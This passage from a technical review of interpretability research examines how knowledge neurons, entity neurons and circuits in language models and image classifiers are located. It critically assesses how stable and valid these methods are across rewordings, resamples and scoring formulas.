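An image in the top 0.2% by activation has nearly eight times the effect of an average image, so activation is informative. But these images are so few that together they account for very little of the total effect. More than a fifth of the effect comes from the half of the images that activate the channel least. The effect is more concentrated in late layers, where the top 10% of images account for 39% of it, than in the first layer, where they account for 12%. Oikarinen and Weng add up absolute changes, so small accidental effects count towards the total even if they help on one image and hurt on the next. This makes the effect look somewhat more evenly spread than it would if they counted only effects that consistently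 help.

A neuron can therefore matter for a prediction without activating strongly on that image, and a method that starts by selecting strongly activated neurons will miss it. Noisy copies of one image also can't show what the neuron does on other images. To find neurons that matter for the network as a whole, we have to score them on many different images, as Ghorbani and Zou (2020) did in *Neuron Shapley*.

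Ghorbani and Zou scored neurons with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. A neuron's score is the average drop in accuracy when it is removed, taken over many random orders of removing the neurons one by one. If two neurons do the same job, each gets credit in the orders where the other was removed first, so the score accounts for redundancy. In Inception-v3, a classifier with 17,216 channels, removing the ten with the highest scores reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty reduced it to 8%. Removing twenty random channels made no difference. They computed the scores on one half of the ImageNet validation images and tested the removals on the other half, so the ranking held on images not used to compute it.

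## Neurons said to store a fact, tested on rewordings of the question

For a language model, a reworded question is the closest equivalent of a noisy copy of an image. "The capital of Ireland is" and "Ireland's capital is the city of" call for the same answer, so if a few neurons store the fact, they should matter for both wordings. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) built a method on this expectation in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. Lengerich and colleagues had looked for steady activations, but Dai and colleagues scored each neuron's effect on the answer for every wording. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most wordings and called them knowledge neurons.

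### How the method selects neurons

The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of the gap. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. They represented a fact as a triple such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin) and prompted the model with sentences that leave out the last member. The sentences came from ParaRel, a collection of templates written by experts, which gave them about nine prompts for each of 27,738 facts. The selection has four steps:

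1. For each prompt, compute every neuron's integrated gradients at the gap, where F is the probability of the correct answer and the activation moves from zero to its actual value in 20 steps.
2. Keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt.
3. Compare the prompts, and keep only the neurons that passed step 2 on more than 70% of them (at least seven out of nine). This share is a consensus threshold.
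4. For each relation, such as "capital of", raise or lower the consensus threshold by five percentage points at a time until its facts have between two and five neurons on average.

The last step of the method sets the small number of neurons per fact, so that number is not evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts.

In practice, the scores probably only approximate ablation effects. Dai and colleagues took 13.3 seconds to process a fact with nine prompts. Varying each neuron separately would have required 6.6 million gradient computations in that time, so they presumably varied many neurons together.

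Dai and colleagues meant the consensus threshold to remove neurons that help with grammar or particular words in the prompt. They assumed that the neurons for a fact are the same in every prompt, while those for grammar and vocabulary change with the wording if the prompts are diverse enough. The second assumption is doubtful because every prompt about the Irish capital names Ireland, has a gap where a noun belongs, and requires a city as the answer. A neuron that helps with any of these shared features will recur across the wordings and pass the threshold too.

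### The original tests on BERT

The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact in BERT. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. So the neurons that recurred across wordings of one fact mostly did not recur across facts with different relations.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, in relative terms, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by activation and applied the same filter. Suppressing those neurons lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and about half of them were shared even between unrelated facts. This is good evidence for using gradients instead of activations, but it doesn't show what the filter adds, since both sets went through it.

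They also tried to change facts by editing the outgoing weights of about four neurons, subtracting the embedding of the old answer and adding eight times that of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. To erase a whole relation, they zeroed the outgoing weights of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among its facts. For places of birth, this raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 107% on that relation and by 1% on the others. They presented both experiments as preliminary, and the first failed far too often to count as precise editing.

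### Measuring agreement between wordings

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption that rewordings of a question lead to the same neurons. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied large weights.) They used 27,610 facts from ParaRel and three models that predict the next word: GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They located neurons separately for each wording, without a consensus threshold, and then measured the overlap. If N₁ to Nₖ are the sets for k wordings, a strict measure would be

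|N₁ ∩ … ∩ Nₖ| / |N₁ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ|

This drops to zero if each neuron is missing from even one set, so they used a more lenient consistency score:

CS = (number of neurons in at least two sets) / (number of neurons in at least one set)

For two wordings, both formulas give the Jaccard index. Suppose three wordings give the sets {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}. Of the six neurons, only a is in all three sets, so the strict measure is 1/6. The consistency score also counts b, which is in two sets, so it is 2/6.

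Chen and colleagues scored neurons in three ways to check that the result did not depend on the scoring method. The first was Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients. The second, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word at a time from a placeholder to the real word. The third comes from *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by members of the same team. It starts from the neuron's value on a prompt with one word replaced by a placeholder, instead of from zero.

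They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a cut-off. The cut-off was either fixed at 0.1 or chosen by Otsu's method, which looks for the value that best separates a set of numbers into two groups. The table gives the share of facts that were inconsistent under all three scoring methods.

| Model | Fixed cut-off of 0.1 | Otsu's cut-off | Value of Otsu's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 53% | 0.15 |
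| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 70% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 70% | 0.08 |

The 77% figure for Llama 3, which Chen and colleagues emphasise, depends on the cut-off, and so does the comparison between models. Llama 3 looks much less consistent than Llama 2 with the fixed cut-off, but with Otsu's the two models are about equally consistent. The average scores are more informative. With the fixed cut-off, they were about 0.03 for Llama 3's inconsistent facts and between 0.16 and 0.19 for its consistent ones, so even for "consistent" facts, most of the neurons found for any wording were found for that wording alone.

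The three scoring methods are all versions of integrated gradients and may make the same errors on the same inputs, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among unrelated methods would be.

### A significance test that could not fail

Chen and colleagues also used Welch's t-test to check whether consistent and inconsistent facts have different mean consistency scores. For Llama 3 with the fixed cut-off, the t values were between 105 and 123, with a p-value below one in a million. They conclude that the two kinds of fact are clearly distinct.

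But they had formed the groups by splitting the facts on that same score, so the means had to differ. If the scores of 27,610 facts were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, with no natural groups, cutting at 0.1 would give two halves with means of 0.05 and 0.15 and standard deviations of 0.029. A t-test between these halves would give a t value of about 288. The test would be significant for almost any distribution of scores, so it is not evidence that there are two kinds of fact.

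### Low scores with a stable core

Another problem is that the consistency score tends to fall as the number of wordings grows. Suppose each wording yields ten neurons, five shared by all wordings and five found only for that one. With two wordings, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. With nine wordings, about the average in ParaRel, it is 5/(5 + 45), or 0.1. This puts the fact on the border of being inconsistent, even though half the neurons found for each wording are always the same. If only two of the ten neurons were shared, the score with nine wordings would be 0.027, close to the average for Llama 3's inconsistent facts.

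Dai and colleagues expected many high-scoring neurons to be false positives that don't recur, so they added the filter to remove them. In the example, it would keep exactly the five stable neurons. A low score on the unfiltered sets is therefore compatible with their account, but it counts against studies that locate a fact from a single wording.

Some of the disagreement may also arise because rewording a question can change the model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that rewording could switch an answer between right and wrong, in the worst case for more than 23% of questions. If a model gets one wording wrong, there is little reason to expect the neurons behind the correct answer to be the same across wordings. Comparing only wordings that the model answers correctly would separate this source of disagreement from the others.

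Causal tracing, like integrated gradients, can give unstable results. It adds noise to the name in the prompt, then restores the original activations one place at a time to find where this brings back the right answer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. For the Space Needle in Seattle, it pointed to layer 18 or 14. All the prompts had produced the right next word, so a change of answer cannot explain the differences in these examples.

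### Erasing neurons found from one wording

An editing experiment is a better test than the t-test because it measures something other than the consistency score. Chen and colleagues set the weights of a fact's neurons to zero, then checked whether the model could still answer the original wording of the question, the other wordings, and unrelated questions. They also measured the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table gives the results for Llama 3. The "consistency-aware" rows use a different selection of neurons, explained below.

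| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | From one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | From all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Consistent | Consistency-aware | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2% |
| Inconsistent | From one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | From all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
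| Inconsistent | Consistency-aware | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For consistent facts, erasing the neurons found from one wording worked about as well on the other wordings as on the original. For inconsistent facts, the success rate was 0.34 on the original wording and 0.04 on the others. The contrast was similar in the other two models. On other wordings, the rate in GPT-2 was 0.47 for consistent facts and 0.09 for inconsistent ones, and in Llama 2 it was 0.34 and 0.11. The consistency score therefore helps predict whether erasure will work on other wordings, even though the boundary between the two classes is arbitrary. The result also limits the defence based on a stable core. If the neurons that recur across wordings carried the fact, they would be in the set found from any one wording, and erasing that set should have damaged all the wordings.

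Erasing the neurons from all wordings together raised the rate on other wordings to 0.40, but it also more than doubled perplexity and lowered the score on unrelated questions from 0.90 to 0.50. If that score is the share of unrelated questions the model still answers as before, the edit disrupted half of the unrelated answers and only 40% of the answers it was supposed to remove, which is hard to call erasing a fact. Some of the damage comes from the number of neurons erased, because sets that overlap little have a large union. A control that erases the same number of random neurons would show how much.

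Editing is also an imperfect test of where a fact is stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* cites earlier work finding that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing identifies. An edit can succeed somewhere other than where the model normally retrieves the fact, for example by overriding a later step. The rates on the original wording are also low, around a third in every row, which suggests that these neurons control only part of what produces the answer.

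### The "query localization" account

Chen and colleagues propose that, for inconsistent facts, each wording of the query has its own knowledge neurons, and the attention blocks select which of them become active. They call this query localization and treat the older view, in which a fact has one fixed set of neurons, as a special case.

To support the first half, they suppressed or amplified several sets of neurons and measured the probability of the answer to one wording of the question. The neurons found for that wording had the largest effect. For inconsistent facts, the neurons common to all the other wordings had a much smaller effect. But a fact gets a low consistency score when few neurons are common to its wordings, so this set must often have been very small or empty.

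For the second half, the researchers suppressed the parts of the attention blocks with the highest attention scores. The activations of the current wording's knowledge neurons fell, and so did the probability of the answer, while random neurons and the neurons belonging to other wordings changed little. This fits the idea that attention selects neurons, but it also has a simpler explanation. In a transformer, only attention can bring information about Ireland to the position where the model must produce the answer, so suppressing it will weaken any neuron that was responding to that information. Neurons that were already barely active would change little because they have little activation to lose.

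Redundancy could produce similar results without separate neurons for each query. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* found pairs of neurons in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT where the model needs only one of the two to answer, like a and b at the point (1, 1) in the two-neuron network. If a model can retrieve a fact through several sets of neurons, a small change in wording can change which set gets the higher scores. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) supports this account at the level of layers. It traces how models load facts about a named thing and finds that each fact needs processing by several layers, with no single layer where retrieval happens. To tell the two accounts apart, one could erase the neurons found for one wording and check whether the model then answers that wording using neurons previously found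 only for other wordings.

### Selecting neurons by mean and spread

From their account, Chen and colleagues derived a new way to choose neurons for editing. A neuron's consistency-aware score combines the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its importance scores over all wordings of the question:

CAS = 0.7μ − 0.3σ

They edit the neurons whose CAS is more than 0.3 times the highest. A neuron that scores 1 on all nine wordings has a CAS of 0.7. One that scores 1 on a single wording and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so its CAS is slightly negative, and raising that single score would not make it positive. If the best neuron scores 1 on every wording, the cut-off is 0.21. A neuron that scores either 1 or 0 then needs a 1 on at least five of the nine wordings, because five give a CAS of 0.24 and four give only 0.16. The rule works like a softer consensus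 threshold, in which higher scores on some wordings can make up for low scores on others.

For Llama 3's inconsistent facts, erasing high-CAS neurons had a success rate of 0.30 on other wordings, compared with 0.04 for neurons from one wording, and perplexity rose by only 9%. The average of the three editing measures increased from 0.43 to 0.51. Using high-CAS neurons made little difference for consistent facts. The researchers also edited 100 facts in sequence and repeated this five times. Editing high-CAS neurons had a success rate of 0.41 on other wordings, compared with 0.08 for neurons from one wording, but the score on unrelated questions was lower (0.39 compared with 0.48).

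This is a real improvement for anyone who would otherwise edit from a single wording, but it is less clear that it supports query localization. If every wording had its own neurons, there would be no consistent neurons to select, and the method should fail on the facts where it helps most. Its success suggests that even inconsistent facts have some neurons that matter across wordings. Many of these may fall just below the cut-off on any one wording but stand out in the average. The method may also simply select more neurons, and comparing sets of equal size would help to show whether that explains the improvement.

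A comparison with Dai and colleagues' original filter would also be useful, because that filter already used several wordings and both baselines here (one wording, and the union of all of them) leave it out. A test on new wordings would help too, because the CAS is computed from the same wordings that are apparently used to measure how well the edit generalises. This gives it an advantage over a method that uses only one wording.

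Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, extended the approach to multiple languages. Earlier work located a fact's neurons using one query per language, then kept the neurons common to Chinese and English. They criticise this because each of the two sets is uncertain. Their method uses the mean and variance of each neuron's score over several rewordings in seven languages. They report that a single edit to the resulting neurons can change a fact in all seven.

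### The same procedure finds grammar neurons

A neuron that recurs across every wording may still not store a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with the noun after it. For each combination of word and noun, they used 1,000 sentences as prompts and searched for neurons that recurred.

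They found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The plural neuron passed the filter for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron passed for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". The neurons for grammar were in the same top layers as those for facts, and the procedure concentrated on a few neurons to a similar degree in both cases. The filter removes neurons tied to whatever varies between the prompts, so it can keep grammatical neurons when the grammar stays the same, as it did here.

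Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely, as expected. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the rule of grammar. They argue that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" and that it is a mistake to call these patterns knowledge.

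Suppressing the neurons changed the model's probabilities but overturned at most 5.2% of its choices between the correct and incorrect form. For facts, the paper cites an earlier evaluation in which the knowledge-neuron edit succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Experiments will not settle the part of this dispute that is about the meaning of the word "knowledge". Finding a grammar neuron with the same procedure also does not prove that the neurons it finds for facts are unrelated to those facts. The critique does show that we cannot tell what a neuron does just from its passing the filter, and that a neuron can shift probabilities quite reliably without determining which answer the model gives.

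### Routing neurons mistaken for stores of facts

In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, some of the same neurons score highly on prompts about different facts. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) scored that layer's 3,072 neurons with integrated gradients on 20 prompts, each about a different fact, and took the top 20 neurons for each prompt. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for between 16 and 19 of the prompts. Because of these eight alone, two prompts would share five to seven of their top 20 neurons on average, giving a Jaccard index of at least 0.14, compared with about 0.003 expected by chance.

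A neuron that stored the capital of France should not be especially important for a question about a planet or a chemical symbol. When Balogh set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Suppressing attention heads instead lowered the probability by 1.4 points.

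Balogh's explanation is that many of these neurons have a routing function. They push the output towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and", which is often right in ordinary text but interferes when the next word should be "Paris". In this account, the facts reach the last layer through the residual stream from earlier attention blocks, and the last MLP block only strengthens or weakens their signal. The neurons have high scores because this change in signal strength has a large effect on the answer.

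The result is hard to apply to Dai and colleagues' neurons because Balogh used one prompt per fact, a fixed top 20 in one layer, and no consensus threshold. Dai and colleagues also kept only neurons with large positive scores, which should have excluded any whose removal raises the probability, since integrated gradients should give those negative scores. Balogh's list may rank neurons by the size of the effect in either direction, or removing 20 neurons together may have a different effect than their separate scores would predict. In BERT, suppressing the selected neurons lowered the probability of the answer, and unrelated facts shared almost none of them. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's neurons store facts.

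But the GPT-2 result does show why recurrence needs a comparison with other facts. If the eight neurons also recur across the wordings of each question, a consensus threshold would not remove them, and the consistency score would count them as evidence that the fact is well localized. Chen and colleagues' score compares only wordings of the same fact, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that matters for the Irish capital from one that matters for nearly every sentence. Neither the threshold nor the score tests specificity, that is, whether changing the neurons harms the target more than it harms other questions.

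### Recurrence combined with a test on other names

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, included such a test in a search for neurons that represent a person or place. They gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", so the name stayed the same while the question changed. They measured each neuron's activation at the end of the name and expressed it relative to that neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 general prompts. This takes care of neurons that respond to everything, which caused trouble for activation precision in the image classifier. If z is the standardised activation, the ranking uses

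S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. The highest-ranked neuron is the candidate for that name.

They then multiplied the candidate's activation by a negative number and checked whether the model lost facts about the target while still working normally. In Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of 200 candidates passed. For Barack Obama, multiplying by −3 reduced a normalised measure of recall from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. This pushes the neuron well outside its normal range, so the experiment shows that the neuron can disrupt recall more clearly than it shows how much the model normally depends on it. The effects were weaker and less consistent in most of the other models they tried.

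The ranking is also uncertain because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per name. The standard deviation of two values can be close to zero by chance, and this will happen often among roughly half a million neurons. This may explain some of the 69 failed candidates. Unlike ranking by consistency alone, the causal test protects against such chance results.

The neurons that passed do not store single facts either, since suppressing one affects many facts about the same person or place. Yona and colleagues found the same neuron when they misspelled a name or wrote it in another language, which suggests that the neuron represents more than a string of letters. But they also list one neuron for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy, so these neurons may not be specific to one person or place. The two names in each pair end in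 the same word, which is where the researchers measured the activation.

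## How causal effects vary between inputs, and what this does to circuits

Neurons located from one wording of a question often fail to control the answer to other wordings, but estimated scores cannot show how much of this is estimation error and how much is a real difference in effects between inputs. Méloux and colleagues separated the two by measuring exact effects, one input at a time. Like most researchers in this section, they score connections between components instead of neurons. A component is usually a whole attention head or MLP block, and a connection is the path through the residual stream by which one component's output reaches another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. The selected connections form a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to account for a behaviour.

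These findings about connections matter for neurons because researchers select both in the same way. They patch each unit or estimate its effect from gradients, average over inputs, and keep the units with the highest scores. Either selection can be unstable if effects vary between inputs or many scores are close to the cut-off. The exact figures do not apply to neurons, however, because a connection leaving an MLP block carries the combined output of thousands of neurons, whose fluctuations may cancel or add up. Overlap between sets of neurons therefore has to be measured separately, and the next section covers those measurements.

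### Exact effects and gradient estimates

Méloux and colleagues used three standard tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". In subject-verb agreement, it has to choose between singular and plural verbs. In Greater-Than, it has to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a number above 52.

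When every connection in GPT-2 small was patched on every IOI and Greater-Than input, the coefficient of variation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about 0.5. These effects contain no estimation error, so a connection's importance must differ between inputs of the same task, or between the contrasting inputs paired with them.

They then scored the same connections with EAP, which estimates the patching effect from a single gradient. The estimates were smaller on average than the exact effects but varied more relative to their mean, with a standard deviation that often exceeded it. As a rough guide, if the estimation errors average out to zero and are independent of the real effects, the two variances add. An increase in the coefficient of variation from 0.5 to 1 would then mean that the variance is four times as large and that three quarters of it is estimation error.

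### How often one input misranks two units

A coefficient of 0.5 may sound modest, but it makes a single input almost useless for ranking units of similar importance. Suppose that two units have mean effects of 1.0 and 0.9, each with a coefficient of variation of 0.5. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.45. If the effects are independent and normally distributed, the difference between them has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of

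√(0.5² + 0.45²) = 0.67

The weaker unit gets the higher score whenever the difference is negative. Zero is 0.1/0.67 = 0.15 standard deviations below the mean difference, so this happens on 44% of inputs. Averaging over n inputs divides the standard deviation by √n. With 100 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.067 and the probability of a wrong ranking falls to about 7%. The table also shows the result for a coefficient of 1, as with many EAP estimates.

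| Inputs averaged | Wrong ranking, coefficient 0.5 | Wrong ranking, coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 47% |
| 10 | 32% | 41% |
| 100 | 7% | 23% |
| 1,000 | below 0.001% | 1% |

The effects of two units are rarely independent in practice. If both units matter more on the same inputs, with a correlation of 0.8, much of the variation cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other, and the error with 100 inputs drops to 0.05%. Redundant units are especially hard to rank because they substitute for each other. One matters more when the other matters less, so their effects are negatively correlated, and at a correlation of −0.8 the error with 100 inputs rises to 13%.

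Averaging scores across inputs only helps determine which unit has the larger mean effect. If the scores are exact, the second unit is more important on 44% of inputs, and someone explaining one of those predictions should use the scores for that input instead of the average.

### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues tested how this variation affects the circuits selected by EAP-IG, the version of EAP that averages the gradient over several points. They used bootstrap resampling to draw 100 datasets from the original, each the same size but with some examples repeated and others missing, and ran the whole selection procedure on each. They also tried new datasets from the same source and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

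| Task | Model | Bootstrap resamples | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
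| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size share 72% of their connections when their index is 0.561, and 89% when it is 0.799. Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more robust to rewording than to sampling noise.

This conclusion is doubtful. The two averages cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. The gap is even wider on the five rows that have all three figures, where the averages are 0.43 for bootstrap resamples, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. But bootstrap resampling is meant to imitate the noise of drawing a new dataset of the same size, so the first two figures should be similar. The circuits also differed in quality. On IOI, circuits from bootstrap resamples of the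 data for Llama 3.2 1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The datasets probably differed in size or content, which may explain more of the gap than the type of change does.

The index was lower in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which has about a tenth as many parameters. Training Llama to follow instructions made little difference to the index. Two kinds of model are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences, but the result is a reason not to assume that a circuit found in a small model would be as stable in a larger one.

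### The choice of method, and a proposed minimum

The circuit also depends on how researchers score the connections and combine the scores. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations in the instruction-tuned Llama. On Greater-Than, changing how EAP-IG combined scores and what it used as the replacement activation produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an index of 0.086. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of inputs, so neither was clearly better. On IOI, two circuits of six and nine connections shared only one. Each disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so it is hard to regard either as an explanation of the behaviour.

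Some connections recur despite these choices. In GPT-2 small, the researchers produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than while varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80%. The procedure therefore narrows the search quite reliably to about 1.4% of the connections, but whether it includes most of those in a given circuit depends on the settings.

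Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task, the agreement task in GPT-2 small, reaches that minimum.

A fixed minimum for the index is stricter for small circuits. If two circuits of six connections differ in just one, the index is 5/7, or 0.71, and they fail. Two circuits of 100 connections can differ in 11 and still pass. Circuits that include nearly the whole network pass automatically. The minimum is more informative when reported with the size of the circuit, the overlap expected by chance, and a measure of how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The index also counts every connection equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could keep a stable core of important connections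 while its weaker ones change.

### Keeping only what survives resampling

Resampling can also help to select a circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, compute a connection's score on τ bootstrap resamples and keep the connection if a confidence interval around its mean score μ lies entirely on one side of a threshold. The interval is

μ ± 1.96 · σ/√τ

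where σ is the standard deviation of the score between resamples. The idea is sensible, but this interval is too narrow. Each resample already gives an average over the whole dataset, so σ itself is the standard error, and dividing it by √τ makes the interval shrink as one adds resamples without adding any data. Suppose that μ and σ are both 0.1. The interval without the division runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so even the sign of the effect is uncertain. With 100 resamples, the printed formula gives 0.08 to 0.12, and the connection passes a threshold of zero easily. In practice, the filter may remove very little.

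Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a consensus threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. They apply it to neurons in image classifiers and to connections in GPT-2 small. They repeatedly delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run the selection procedure on what remains, and record how often it selects each unit. A unit is in the circuit if the procedure selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and out if the procedure rejects it in more than a share τ. Otherwise they make no decision and leave the unit out. For every unit with a decision, that decision stays the same (with high statistical confidence) after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

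r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. With p = 0.5, r is 0 for any τ, so the guarantee covers no changed examples. A useful guarantee therefore requires selecting circuits from small fractions of the data, which makes each run noisier and leaves more units undecided.

Removing unstable units also seems to improve the circuits. In the best cases, Anani and colleagues report 56% higher accuracy on unusual images with up to 41% fewer neurons, and language circuits with 80% fewer connections and no loss of accuracy. But the guarantee covers only a few changed examples. If every photograph of a crocodile shows water, a neuron that detects water will remain after every round of deletion. The guarantee also does not apply to rewording all the prompts in a dataset, which involves far more than five substitutions.

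### Scoring connections by conductance

Some instability comes from the scoring formula itself. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) replaces the EAP-IG formula with conductance and calls the result CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path between the two prompts, while conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step. EAP-IG therefore gives every gradient the same weight, even where the activation hardly moves. This can produce a wrong ranking, as an example based on the paper's proof shows. Suppose one connection's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three equal steps, where the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The output rises by 2/3, which is also the connection's CEAP score, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11.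 A second connection that raises the output by 1 at a constant gradient scores 1 with both methods, so EAP-IG ranks it below the first even though its effect is larger.

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks connections in the same order as their patching effects whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions. Redundant units break this condition because the effect of one depends on the other, as in the two-neuron network.

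CEAP was tested on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each sentence template, one circuit was selected from each of four samples of 1,000 prompts, and all six pairs of circuits were compared. The overlap was generally at least as high as with EAP-IG. CEAP's circuits did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better than EAP-IG's, so the main benefit is stability.

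### Different templates, different circuits

Some variation in importance scores comes from the model itself, so a better formula cannot remove it. Wu and colleagues selected a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in different templates. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts formed two groups by template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups.

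Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found similar groups with an unrelated method that traces what makes each attention head attend to a particular word. The method needs neither patching nor contrasting inputs. On IOI, the circuits of GPT-2 small split into two groups according to which of the two people the sentence names first, and surface wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, wording mattered more and produced a larger number of small groups. The changes in wording that change a circuit therefore depend on the model.

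If a model uses different circuits for different templates, scores averaged over all the templates may not describe any of those circuits. Suppose that ten connections matter for template A and ten others for template B, all equally, and that half of the prompts use each template. All 20 connections then have the same average score. A circuit of 20 connections will be identical in every resample, with an index of 1, although on each prompt half of its connections do nothing. If the circuit is limited to ten connections, it will contain those for whichever template is more common in the resample, and the index between two resamples will be either 1 or 0.

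This helps explain why Wu and colleagues find almost no overlap while Méloux and colleagues report an index of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Wu and colleagues compare circuits for single prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues compare circuits averaged over whole datasets. Averages can agree closely if the datasets contain similar mixtures of prompts, even when the circuits for single prompts differ. The near-zero overlap also comes from verb agreement, a task the paraphrasing experiment left out.

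Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of templates is unlimited. But the overlap between circuits for different templates is not always near zero. They also examined models trained on Python code, with circuits that contained about 5% of all connections. In the ordinary dense models, the average overlap index was between 0.37 and 0.42, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. Training models to use very few non-zero weights did not clearly merge the circuits for different templates.

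Wu and colleagues also report one case in which a circuit had the opposite of its intended effect. They selected a circuit on the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent", keeping the circuit's connections intact and fixing all others at their values from the contrasting prompt. They then measured the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. For the second prompt, this margin was 0.12 in the full model and −0.22 with the borrowed circuit, so the singular became more likely. Applying the second prompt's circuit to the first prompt mostly worked, with the margin falling from 0.35 to 0.26. The two circuits had an overlap index of 0.126. One pair of prompts cannot show how often such failures happen, or whether low overlap predicts them.

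### Different circuits that do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between conditions by keeping the template fixed and varying how common the words were in the training data. The model read five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and had to predict the target. The researchers took three samples of each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a control that mixed them), which gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models.

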